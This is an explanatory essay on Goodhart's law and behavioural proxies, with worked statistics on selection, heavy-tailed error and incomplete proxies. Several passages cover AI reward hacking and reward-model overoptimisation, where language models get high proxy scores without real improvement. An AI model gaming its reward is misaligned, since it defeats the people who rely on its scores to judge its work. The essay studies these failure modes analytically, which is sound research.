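# Goodhart's law and behavioural proxies for human values

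## What Goodhart's law says and what a proxy is

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once decisions or rewards depend on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. Educators, managers and artificial intelligence researchers have since adopted it, because they often want something they cannot measure and so measure something related instead.

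A step count is a simple case. Health is hard to measure, and a wristband counts steps cheaply. Health is the *true quantity* here, the good that one actually cares about, and the step count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. openDemocracy's *When special measures become ordinary* describes life insurers that offer incentives to customers who share the data from their wearables. Suppose an insurer goes further and pays for the steps themselves, with a discount for anyone who averages 10,000 a day. The count is now a *target*, meaning a measure to which someone has tied decisions, rewards or training. (In everyday speech "target" can also mean the goal itself, but in this sense the target is the step count and never health.)

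The result depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly people or machines select or act to raise the measure. A discount of £5 a year will change almost nobody's behaviour. At £500, some customers will start walking to work, some will put the wristband on their dog, and somebody will go running on a sprained ankle. All their counts rise, but the walkers become healthier, the dog owners' health stays the same, and the runner's health gets worse. Only the runner is a case of *proxy failure*, a rise in the proxy that brings a fall in the true quantity. The dog owners make the count a less accurate measure of health but don't harm anyone.

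### From monetary policy to university audit

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they began trying to control a monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the money in an economy) that had moved steadily with nominal incomes. Goodhart tells the story in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog. Each country chose the aggregate whose relationship with nominal incomes had been most stable, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a boom and bust in property would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen.

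At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. It resembles the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a new policy changes people's incentives, so they no longer behave as they did in the old data. Goodhart thinks his own remark is somewhat more general, because the authorities adapt as well. They want to hit the targets they set, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation to claim success. socialscience.international's *Charles Goodhart* quotes a stronger version from his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*, without the "tend to": a regularity will collapse whenever a government relies on it for control.

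The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from studying social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in 1974, proposes two "pessimistic laws". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The second is that greater use also makes the indicator more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

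Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves, illustrate both. Departments under pressure to raise the rate could leave complaints unrecorded, or wait to record them until they had made an arrest, which falsifies the figure. Campbell also reports a finding from Jerome Skolnick's study of police work that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some he had not committed. This distorted sentencing as well as the statistics.

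Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he claimed that his laws held "at least for the U.S. scene". His better examples make comparisons, such as the one between the vote and the census in Chicago. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Soviet planners had found the value, weight and number of goods useful for summarising a factory's output until each became an official goal. Then a nail factory with a quota by weight made the largest nails, and one with a quota by number made the smallest. Campbell also noticed exceptions, such as the cost-of-living index, which already fed into government decisions but seemed relatively immune to distortion. He wanted researchers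 to find out why.

Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* appeared in 1975, the year of the Sydney conference. Kerr argued that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Campbell describes an employment office that did this. It rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, so staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. This could happen even if the count of placements was accurate. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that some of this folly is sensible, since modern organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals. On their view, an outsider who sees a mismatch between the reward and the official aim cannot assume it is a mistake.

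The wording of Goodhart's law that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, about the inspection of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, and Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, has nearly the same sentence, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both writers blamed accountability for turning an exam grade from a description of how students have done into a statement of how they ought to do.

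These claims differ, so evidence for one may not support another. Goodhart's is about what happens to a relationship between two variables when somebody uses one to control the other. Campbell claims that more use of a measure brings more corruption, and that the underlying activity suffers too. Kerr's claim can hold even if the measure does not deteriorate. Strathern's sentence is better taken as a warning than as a law, because read literally it allows no exceptions, and a single target that stayed a decent measure would refute it. Campbell's cost-of-living index looks like a possible example.

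Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have restated the law more abstractly. In *Goodhart's Law*, Bloom and Nesov say that a proxy for some value ceases to be a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimisation pressure. This version doesn't require anyone to cheat or even know that a target exists, since a program that searches for high scores is enough. Deliberate gaming is only one of the four mechanisms they list.

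### Three things called "values"

When the true quantity is called "human values", it is often unclear what someone means. The phrase can refer to *personal values*, the broad goals that a person treats as guiding principles, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Psychologists usually measure these with Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires. The phrase can also refer to what someone wants from a given service or choice, such as a quick route home, or to what is good for the person, which they may not want or know about.

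A nurse who puts care for others above nearly everything opens a video app after a late shift. She wants twenty minutes of comedy but watches for ninety, when sleep would have done her more good. Her watch time carries almost no information about her benevolence. It is some evidence of what she wanted, though poor evidence if she meant to stop and didn't. In her case, more watching probably means lower welfare, not higher. A study could show that watch time tracks one of these (benevolence, wants or welfare) very well without showing whether it tracks the other two.

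If asked, she would give a *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want or value. A preference inferred from what she watched would be a *revealed preference*, though economists and philosophers dispute how much such inferences can establish.

### Traces, correlation and validity

The app's record is a *behavioural trace*, meaning a record that ordinary activity leaves behind and that nobody made for measurement. A phone company's call log is another. A log of forty calls in a week, thirty-eight of them under two minutes, gives the company all it needs for a bill, but the caller could be a sociable person, a courier, or someone with a parent in hospital.

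*From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such records with a thermometer. We know what a thermometer reading means because thermometers are built to measure temperature. It is far less clear what a Twitter hashtag measures, or whether it measures anything reliably. A retweet can express agreement or dislike, so two researchers can count the same retweets and believe they are studying different things. Researchers therefore have to establish afterwards what a record measures, and they mostly do this with correlations.

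A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. If five people walk 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps a day and score 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 respectively on a fitness test, the correlation between steps and fitness is 0.8. If both quantities follow bell curves in the wider population, a correlation of 0.8 gives a person in the top half for steps about an 80% chance of being in the top half for fitness. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the correlation. If all five people added 2,000 false steps to their counts, it would still be 0.8.

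Many studies sort people into high and low scorers and report an *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model ranks a random high scorer above a random low scorer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the two fittest of the five people are the high scorers and the other three are the low scorers, there are six pairs of one high and one low scorer. The fitter person has the higher step count in five of them. In the sixth, the unfit person walks 10,000 steps and the fit person walks 8,000. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

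Neither number establishes *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the attribute its users claim it measures. Simons and colleagues separate this from reliability, which is whether the measure captures anything consistently. Suppose people wear two wristbands at once and the two counts correlate at 0.95, which is excellent reliability. If the counts also correlate at only 0.2 with a treadmill test, but at 0.6 with having a job that involves standing, then the wristbands reliably measure something closer to occupation than to fitness.

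Poor reliability also makes real relationships look weaker. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.36. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the trace has little to do with the attribute, or just that one of the measures is unreliable.

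In their demonstration, Simons and colleagues had a large language model rate tweets for how certain, how important and how moralised the writer's attitude was, using prompts adapted from existing questionnaires. The ratings were consistent with one another but only partly met the tests of validity. Simons and colleagues also caution against treating the external measure used to check a new one as the truth. If a new measure of extraversion disagrees with ratings by friends, either could be wrong, because both are imperfect indicators. The same applies when researchers check a trace against a questionnaire, because the questionnaire is also a proxy.

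### Describing a group, judging a person, setting a target

How good a proxy has to be depends on how people use it. *Hit-and-miss affair*, a 1997 article in the education weekly Tes, listed four purposes that British policy gave to one series of national school tests: assessing pupils, providing information about schools, measuring each school against its targets, and measuring the whole country against national ones. The article called this far too much for a single set of tests. These purposes involve three uses of a proxy: describing a group, judging an individual and serving as a target.

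Describing a group is the use that tolerates the most error, because random errors cancel in the average. If a wristband misjudges each person's activity by about 3,000 steps, too high as often as too low, the average over 10,000 people will be off by only about 30 (3,000 divided by the square root of 10,000). Errors in the same direction do not cancel, so a comparison of two towns will be misleading if people in one of them leave their wristbands at home.

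A proxy's errors can't average out when it is used to judge one person. Suppose a health service uses low step counts to find people in poor health, and 50 people in a population of 1,000 are in poor health. If both groups' counts follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.88, which sounds strong, would allow a cut-off that catches roughly 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 people flagged, or 17%, would be in poor health. A statistician who knew both error rates could still work back from the 230 flags to the correct total of 50, so the same data can give a sound estimate for the population even when most of the people flagged are not in poor health.

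Both calculations assume that people go on behaving as they did when the error rates were worked out, and this assumption fails once the measure becomes a target. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost this value once scores became the goal. Better record-keeping does not necessarily prevent this. The American military introduced the "body count" in Vietnam to replace inflated and unverifiable estimates of enemy casualties with a number that officers could check. The count then became a way to grade units, and Campbell traced the massacre at My Lai partly to the demand for bodies.

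Evidence that a proxy works as a target therefore has to come from a setting where the proxy is already rewarded and someone measures the true quantity separately. Campbell's example is a scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, and it took an outside evaluator to uncover this. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test.

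## How selection on a proxy weakens its link to the true quantity

The Texarkana contractors were gaming a test, but a proxy can also fail when nobody games it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on Garrabrant's online post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, describes four mechanisms by which proxies fail. A "regulator" in the paper is anyone who cares about a true quantity but can see only a proxy for it, and who keeps whatever scores above a threshold on that proxy.

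### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart happens when a proxy is the true quantity plus random error. A high score usually means that both the true quantity and the error are high, so the highest scorers tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Height helps in basketball, but so do many other things. Garrabrant puts the best player at only 6 feet 3 inches and thinks a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. Every inexact proxy has this problem because it contains some error.

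In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the true quantity changes at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, was that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the regulator has oversimplified the relationship, for example by fitting a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the ordinary range. Sometimes the measurement fails, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings understate the likely damage. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation in AI training pushes a system towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to train its evaluator, where superficial features dominate the score.

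Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator changes the world instead of choosing among the things already in it. Someone who maps the wind speeds in a region and then fills it with windmills will alter the wind, making the map wrong. A teacher who rewrites pupils' grades raises the proxy without teaching them anything. Coaching is a subtler case. Suppose the same pupils tend to do well on two different tests, partly because some of them are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on both may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall because pupils now differ less in test-taking skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from AI in which long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

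Adversarial Goodhart requires someone else, with different goals, who responds to the proxy. In the usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant call only "supposedly" historical, a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras and kill them for the money. It can also happen without a bounty, as when a hopeful player who knows that scouts want tall people lies about their own height. The same act can be a case of either causal or adversarial Goodhart. If a teacher falsifies grades that only the teacher uses, the case is causal, but if a school inspector relies on those grades, it is adversarial.

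Only adversarial Goodhart requires an intelligent opponent. Regressional Goodhart requires noise and selection, and extremal Goodhart requires selection strong enough to reach a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, but the person intervening can be honest. The mechanisms often occur together. In the insurance scheme from the previous section, the customers who strapped their wristbands to dogs were an example of adversarial Goodhart, but even if every customer had ignored the discount, the highest step counts would have contained more error than the average ones.

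### What noise alone does

Suppose a running club wants to find the 100 fittest people in a town of 10,000 but has only everyone's step counts, recorded before anyone knew the club would look at them. Call the step count M and fitness V, and standardise both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume M and V are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve, as does any weighted sum of the two. Let their correlation, r, be 0.3, close to many of the correlations researchers have measured between digital traces and personality.

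To find the expected fitness for a given step count, we can split V into a part that M predicts and a remainder e, writing V = rM + e. The covariance of e with M is the covariance of V with M, which is r, minus r times the variance of M, which is 1, so it is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so e averages zero at every step count. The expected V of someone with M = m is therefore rm. A person two standard deviations above average in steps should be 0.6 standard deviations above average in fitness.

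The top 1% by step count is everyone above 2.33 standard deviations. The average M in that group is the height of the bell curve at 2.33 divided by the share of people beyond it, or 0.02665 / 0.01 = 2.67. Their average fitness is 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80. The same calculation for other cut-offs gives:

| Group chosen by step count | Average M | Average V | Correlation of M and V within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
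| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.01 | 0.08 |

The club recruits fitter runners as it gets stricter. A perfect fitness test would have done much better, finding 100 people with an average fitness of 2.67, and about one in five of the club's recruits will be less fit than the average resident. But this is not proxy failure, because expected fitness never falls as step count rises. The same is true for any positive r, however small, so an imperfect correlation alone does not make selection harmful.

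The club's forecast would be badly wrong if it took the step counts at face value. If a step count is fitness plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.3 means that the error's variance is about ten times that of fitness (1/0.3² − 1 = 10.1). On average, only 9% of a winner's margin above the mean count comes from fitness, and the rest is error. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, this form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". Bayes' rule combines a score with what one already knew about the population, and here it turns a step score of 2.67 into a fitness estimate of 0.80.

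This corrects the forecast, but it doesn't help the club find better runners if every count is equally noisy. Shrinking all the counts by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, so the club recruits the same 100 people. The correction changes the choice only when some counts are noisier than others. Someone who averaged 15,000 steps over three days may then rank below someone who averaged 13,000 over a year.

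The last column of the table is closer to Strathern's wording. Among the recruits, the correlation between steps and fitness is only about 0.10, because selection has removed most of the variation in M. The step count is therefore almost useless for telling the better runners among them from the worse. But the slope is still 0.3, as it was for the whole town, so the original regularity has not collapsed, and one could reasonably argue that this is not Goodhart's law at all.

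### When the error has a heavy tail

The club's good result depended on the error following a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine other error distributions. They write the proxy as M = V + X, where V is the true quantity and X is an error independent of V. They then track the correlation between M and V among the cases with the highest M, as that group gets smaller. They call it weak Goodhart if the correlation goes to zero and further selection brings no gain, and strong Goodhart if the correlation becomes negative, so that further selection does harm.

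The outcome depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, which is how quickly large errors become rare. Under a bell curve, an error above four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one above two, and an error above eight is about 50 billion times rarer than one above four. Under a power law, doubling the threshold always makes errors above it rarer by the same factor, perhaps eight. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a tail heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

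Someone whose true quantity is V = 2 needs an error of at least 8 to clear a threshold of 10 on the proxy, while someone at V = 0 needs an error of at least 10. The first person's advantage depends on how much rarer an error of at least 10 is than an error of at least 8. The table gives the first person's chance of clearing each threshold as a multiple of the second's.

| Error | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 100 |
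|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4,700 | 82 million | about 10⁸⁶ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.06 |

With normal errors, stricter selection increasingly favours the better candidate. With exponential errors the advantage stays constant, which produces weak Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the true quantity V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average V of the selected group is constant beyond a certain threshold. With power-law errors the advantage shrinks towards zero. Nearly everyone who clears a threshold of 100 has an enormous error, and such errors are almost equally common among good and bad candidates. In the case they work out, again with V between 0 and 1, the average V first rises with selection and then drops sharply to the average for the unselected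 population, even though the correlation between proxy and true quantity was close to 1 before any selection. A high correlation in the general population therefore doesn't guarantee that a proxy will still track the true quantity under strong selection.

The effect of selection depends on how the error's tail compares with V's. If both follow power laws and V has the heavier tail, the highest scores mostly reflect real merit, and the correlation between score and V in the top slice approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, that correlation eventually turns negative, though perhaps only under selection so strict that few people could ever apply it. In one example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed, it turned negative when selection kept roughly one candidate in four million.

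Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version. When V and the error are independent, and the error's tail is heavy enough compared with V's, the average V of everything above the threshold returns to its unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without bound. They prove a similar result for language models that are rewarded for high scores but penalised for straying from their original behaviour. With heavy-tailed error, some models can get arbitrarily high scores with almost no penalty while being no better than the original. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the term means only that the high score brings no improvement in V. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same problem, compares it to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new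 task loses all its skill at an old one but doesn't become much worse at it than chance.

The running club shows the same effect if ten of the 10,000 wristbands, randomly distributed, have a fault that adds 50,000 steps a day. If the club takes the top 1,000, ten of its recruits are there by mistake, and average fitness is 0.52, against 0.53 without the faults. If it takes the top 100, the same ten make up a tenth of the group, and the average is 0.73 instead of 0.80. If it takes only the top ten, it gets the ten people with faulty wristbands, whose average fitness should be about 0. The club therefore does best by being moderately selective. An error that can't exceed 50,000 doesn't have a heavy tail, because no bounded quantity does, but in a town of this size it has much the same effect.

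Even then, the club does no worse on average than it would by picking people at random. This is true whenever the error is independent of V. A person with a higher V needs a smaller boost from the error to clear any given threshold, so their chance of clearing it is at least as good as that of someone with a lower V. The group above the threshold therefore can't have a lower average V than the whole population. With independent errors, strong Goodhart means losing the gains from moderate selection.

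### When the error depends on the true quantity

Selection on a proxy can do worse than a random draw only if the proxy's error depends on V. Suppose the ten false counts come from people with severe tremors, which the wristbands count as steps, and that these people are two standard deviations below average in fitness. A club that recruits the top ten then gets an average V of −2.

Selecting on M can still raise V when the error depends on V. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, found without assuming independence that when V and the error are jointly normal, the average V of the selected group rises without limit as selection tightens, provided V varies more than the error does. This condition guarantees that M and V are positively correlated. For jointly normal variables, a positive correlation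 is enough to keep average V rising, so the calculation for the running club didn't have to assume that errors in the step counts were unrelated to fitness. The correlation within the top slice still goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign" Goodhart.

They also redefined the older labels, calling Goodhart weak if the average V stays below its maximum and strong only if it falls to its minimum. The power-law case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called strong, in which V returns to its unselected average, is therefore weak under the new definitions. The older usage fits better here because it distinguishes further selection that brings no gain from further selection that does harm.

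The results get much worse when the error is heavy-tailed as well as dependent on the true quantity, V. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, V is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to fall on the people with the smallest V. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², selecting roughly the top one in 400 leaves a group whose average V is about 0.0025. A lighter tail on the error makes the selected group's average V fall even faster as the threshold rises, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a small V. The thickness of the tail is therefore not enough to judge the danger when the error depends on the true quantity.

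El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more alarming case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V. This proxy would pass a validation study that checked for bias and unequal noise. But the tail of the error gets slightly heavier as V gets worse, so as selection tightens, the highest scores come increasingly from the worst cases and the average V of the selected group falls without limit. They built the example to show that this is possible, and it does not imply that real measures behave this way.

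Light-tailed errors can still be a problem if they depend on V. Kwa and colleagues describe a population in which scores are noisy for people within one standard deviation of the average V and perfectly accurate for everyone else. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed, but extremely high scores still come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, which limits how much selection can raise V.

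### Whether real measures meet these assumptions

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Keen swimmers and cyclists are fit but take few steps, so the step count understates the fitness of some of the fittest people. Most behavioural traces have a similar problem, because the activities they count or miss are usually part of a way of life that also affects the true quantity. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice" for the reward models they study, which developers use to score language models. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* assumes independence in order to study regressional Goodhart by itself and to show that things can go wrong even without any dependence.

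Tails are harder to judge, because nobody observes the error directly. If the proxy has a light tail, its error almost certainly does too, because a heavy tail in the error would have to cancel with one in V. If the proxy has a heavy tail, it could come from either the error or V. Many counts of behaviour are probably like this. The longest call logs, for instance, will belong to couriers as well as to exceptionally sociable people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to evidence that heavy tails are common in language, networks and economics, and Majka and El-Mhamdi would like researchers to find out which kinds of task have them. Without that work, we know from the theorems only what would follow if a given measure had a given tail.

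Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of some reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 pieces of text from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the fragments of text that such models process) were harder to interpret but still consistent with a light tail. A program that searched for high-scoring strings found none that scored high enough to produce the catastrophic case, though it could search only a minute part of the possible strings. If light tails and independence both held, more optimisation would always help, but Gao and colleagues had found that too much made true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation. The features that earn an undeserved high score may also be features that people dislike.

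Feedback between a system and its users may be one source of heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it shows, and used a proxy that underestimated how quickly the user's taste changes. The proxy and the true quantity had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate recommenders. The recommender with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the candidates was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this is not compelling evidence about real platforms, and their scoring formula probably accounts for much of the result. It awards up to 100,000 points for a single recommendation that matches the user's taste almost exactly, so one or two such matches can determine a recommender's whole score.

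One remedy, which makes sense only if extreme scores are mostly error, is to cap the proxy. If the running club treats every count above 15,000 as 15,000, a faulty wristband can at most tie with an accurate one that reaches the cap. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but that it would backfire where extreme values are real. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so capping an automated trader's reward at some maximum gain or loss would give it no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses.

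Another remedy is to limit the optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless its designers put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. But however little information they can supply, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present state of affairs, provided that some courses of action are better than others. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The running club with ten faulty wristbands similarly did best with moderate selection.

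Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for AI systems meant to satisfy human preferences, nobody can know in advance where to stop optimising a proxy, because nobody can write down the true quantity or, therefore, know the tail of the error. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" and that developers should limit optimisation on principle. However, not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy, and they accept that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Their direct argument for strong Goodhart is that a proxy for something as complicated as human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. This makes large errors likely somewhere, but it doesn't show how common they are compared with real differences in the true quantity.

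How much their argument matters for a proxy depends on whether anyone can measure the true quantity another way, even slowly and at great expense. The running club can put its ten highest scorers on a treadmill and find the faulty wristbands in an afternoon. It has to test those ten because a random sample of 100 residents would have about a 90% chance of including no faulty wristbands. There is no agreed equivalent of the treadmill test for "what people value".

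## What happens to the goods a proxy leaves out

The running club's step count was a noisy measure of fitness. A proxy can also measure some things people care about perfectly but give no information about the rest, as when an arithmetic test measures arithmetic exactly but leaves out curiosity. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. In the model, a robot, the paper's term for any AI agent, maximises a proxy on behalf of a person who cares about more than the proxy covers.

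### A recommender with four goods

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the person cares about. True utility is a single number for how good the state is overall, and it rises whenever any feature rises. Resources are limited, so the features cannot all be high at once, and each feature has a lower bound. The proxy rises with some features and does not depend on the others, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call unmentioned.

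Their example is a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, and limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. Diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

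Suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that the system starts out with a lot of diversity and well-being. If the robot raises both mentioned features together and lowers the other two together, this happens:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

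The proxy is a good guide at first because the system has too little revenue and engagement quality. By the last row, the proxy has risen sevenfold, but true utility is lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss of true utility whichever two features they put in the proxy.

The robot doesn't stop in the third row because it can still raise the proxy. Lowering well-being from 1 to 0 frees one of the 100 units, which is enough to raise revenue from 7 to 7.07 and the proxy from 14 to 14.07. True utility falls by 0.93, but well-being isn't in the proxy, so the robot would make the same trade for a revenue gain of 0.001.

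The general proof has the same steps. Suppose the robot settles in a state where some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources, since every feature uses some. The robot can use them to increase a mentioned feature, which raises the proxy, so that state did not maximise the proxy. So if the robot settles anywhere, every unmentioned feature must be at its lower bound.

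Selecting on a proxy can be worse than a random draw only if the proxy's error depends on the true quantity. A resource limit is one way this dependence can arise. Once the resources have run out, the states with the highest proxy scores have the least of everything else, even if the proxy is measured accurately and nobody cheats.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Having the minimum of every feature the proxy leaves out may not be bad overall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further point of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. True utility is x + y. The best possible state has 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64.

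Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness, x, alone. Starting from (3, 3), where utility is 6, the robot can raise happiness to 3.58 before it runs out of resources, which raises utility to 6.58. After that, every gain in happiness requires giving up some beauty. Utility falls back to 6 at (4, 2) and to 5.17 at (4.17, 1). The final step, to the proxy's maximum at (4.25, 0), removes a full point of beauty to add 0.08 points of happiness, and utility drops to 4.25.

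If the robot starts from (2, 2), where utility is only 4, it ends up in the same place, so maximising the proxy raises utility to 4.25. Utility might have reached 6 on the way, since the robot could have raised happiness to 4 without changing beauty. An incomplete proxy can therefore leave people better off than they were, even when stopping sooner would have been much better for them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that some feature that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. The second is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least u is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Moving far enough from a good state therefore leads to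 one that either exceeds the resource limit or has a utility below u. Diminishing returns tend to make the set compact, because each good becomes a poorer use of resources the more of it there is.

Neth objects to that last proviso. The happiness and beauty example meets the compactness condition, but beauty cannot fall below zero, and someone who starts from (2, 2) gains utility. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would take it there and utility would end at about −5.7. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where *Consequences of Misaligned AI* appeared in 2020, had summarised the theorem in a similar way, saying that the robot can do arbitrarily badly if there are arbitrarily bad states for it to reach.

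Neth also thinks that compactness excludes too much, since no utility function with a lowest possible value can satisfy it. Suppose we squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve that preserves the order of the states. The best state and the robot's choice don't change, and someone who starts from (3, 3) still ends up worse off, but compactness now fails because utility can't fall below 0.

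He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy will then eventually make things worse than they are today. Both conditions hold from (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance holds from (2, 2).

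Suppose a university department maximises its number of publications. It might be better off publishing twice as many papers, each slightly less significant. Actual Balance holds if no number of papers could make up for all of them being as insignificant as possible. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but the department could sensibly argue about whether it holds. It could do so without putting a number on research success, because Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others.

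Some omissions are also harmless. If true utility is x + 2y and a unit of either feature takes the same resources, the best plan is to put all the resources into y, so optimizing a proxy that leaves out x loses no utility.

These results all concern the end of the process and don't show how soon the harm begins. They also assume that the robot can convert every unmentioned feature into a mentioned one. A video app can turn an hour of the nurse's sleep into watch time, but it can't do that with her pension. Neth accepts that a lack of control may prevent proxy failure but thinks it unwise to count on this. The NeurIPS meta-review also recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

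### Changing the proxy or stopping early

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing the features its proxy leaves out, so that it can't run them down. Starting from (3, 3), a robot that must leave beauty at 3 can raise happiness only to 3.58, which gives a utility of 6.58, very near the best possible. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to do in practice, because the omitted features are presumably numerous and often unknown.

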